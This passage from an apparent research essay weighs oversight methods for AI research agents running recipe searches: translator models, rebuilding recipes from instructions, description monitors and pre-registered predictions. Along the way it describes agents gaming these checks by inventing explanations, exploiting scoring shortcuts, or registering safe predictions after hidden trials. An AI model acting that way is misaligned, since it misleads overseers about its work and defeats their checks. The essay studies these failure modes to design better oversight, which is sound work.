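Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model, the solver, solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained using roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method. They did not test the method with people.

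A recipe search could use the same arrangement, with the search agent free to find the best recipe and another agent trained to explain it. However, Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the original. For a recipe, that would mean only that the explanation describes the recipe that won. The explaining agent could invent a reason that the search agent never had. That would matter less to someone who wants to know how the recipe works, because an invented reason can still be correct, but they would have to test the reason.

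### Rebuilding the recipe from instructions

A search could also require the agent to submit written instructions instead of code. A second agent would build the recipe from the instructions, and the search would score only that version. Bertran and colleagues rebuilt recipes after a search to detect overfitting. Doing this during the search would give the first agent a reason to write clearly, because anything it left out could lower its score. It also couldn't get credit for a lucky checkpoint, because the second agent would train the model again.

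If the first agent still trained its own version of each recipe, rebuilding would double the number of training runs. For the 1,601 half-hour attempts that Chen and colleagues report, that would add about 800 processor-hours. For runs as large as those in Hugging Face's search, each rebuild would take about 300 processor-hours, so it would make sense to rebuild only the finalists. The agent would then have less reason to write clearly during the rest of the search.

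The monitor in Chen and colleagues' searches also rejected descriptions that left out a detail a reader would need to reproduce the run. This check takes less compute because it requires no extra training, but the monitor can mistakenly accept an incomplete description.

Instructions can be complete without explaining why a recipe works, as they would be for Overlap Density. Clear instructions can still help people notice an exploit. "Choose the most common answer to each problem" is easy to follow and works when rebuilt, and the exploit is obvious to a person who reads it. But someone has to read it, because the rebuilt recipe will score just as well as the original.

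The second agent may also understand things that people don't. If it uses the same model as the first agent, it may fill in missing steps correctly or make sense of private terms like the "keying" and "meta" in Arcadia Impact's search. A weaker second agent would force the first to explain more, but it might fail to build a sound recipe just because the recipe is difficult. Kirchner and colleagues had a similar problem when their verifier was too strong or too weak.

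### Registering predictions before a run

Chen and colleagues' agents had to write a short paper about each method before training, with its motivation, data, settings and at least five references. The system then froze the text so that the agent could not change its reasons to fit the score.

But a frozen reason is useful only if some result would count against it. One example from the sycophancy search is the prediction that training a model to hold its position under pressure will transfer to new questions. This leaves out how large the improvement should be and where there should be none. In the running example, an agent that thinks A works by speeding up the code could predict that A's advantage will disappear when both versions train for the same number of steps.

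Suppose such a prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if the explanation is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. Each success then triples the odds that the explanation is right. If we start at a 10% chance, three successes raise it to 75%, as long as the predictions are independent. A prediction that would probably come true anyway, such as "the score will go up on a similar benchmark", raises the odds much less.

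Registering predictions takes little computing, since the agent writes only a few more sentences. Testing a prediction takes more, about 16 runs in the running example, but people can register predictions for every recipe and test only the winner's. They can also keep reading affordable by reading only the winners' papers. At $150 an hour and 15 minutes per paper, reading all 1,601 of the agents' papers would cost about $60,000, and reading the ten winners' would cost $375.

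Study contracts specify which runs an agent must complete, and registered predictions record what its explanation implies about the results. An agent can meet both requirements and still avoid the risk of being proved wrong. It can register predictions that almost any explanation would support, or run a small trial first and predict only what the trial already showed. If it is rewarded for accuracy, it may also stick to cautious changes whose effects are easy to predict.

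Accurate predictions don't always come from understanding. Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast which experiments will succeed, so that agents can reserve compute-heavy runs for the most promising ideas. Such a model could be right most of the time without giving a reason for its forecasts. To show understanding, predictions therefore need to cover both whether the score will rise and what happens when someone changes or removes the part of the recipe that is supposed to matter.

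Predictions can also go out of date during a search. Each of the 36 changes in the Parameter Golf winner could have come with a prediction, but most of those predictions would be about versions of the recipe that later changes replaced. Someone would have to decide which ones should still hold for the final recipe and retest them.
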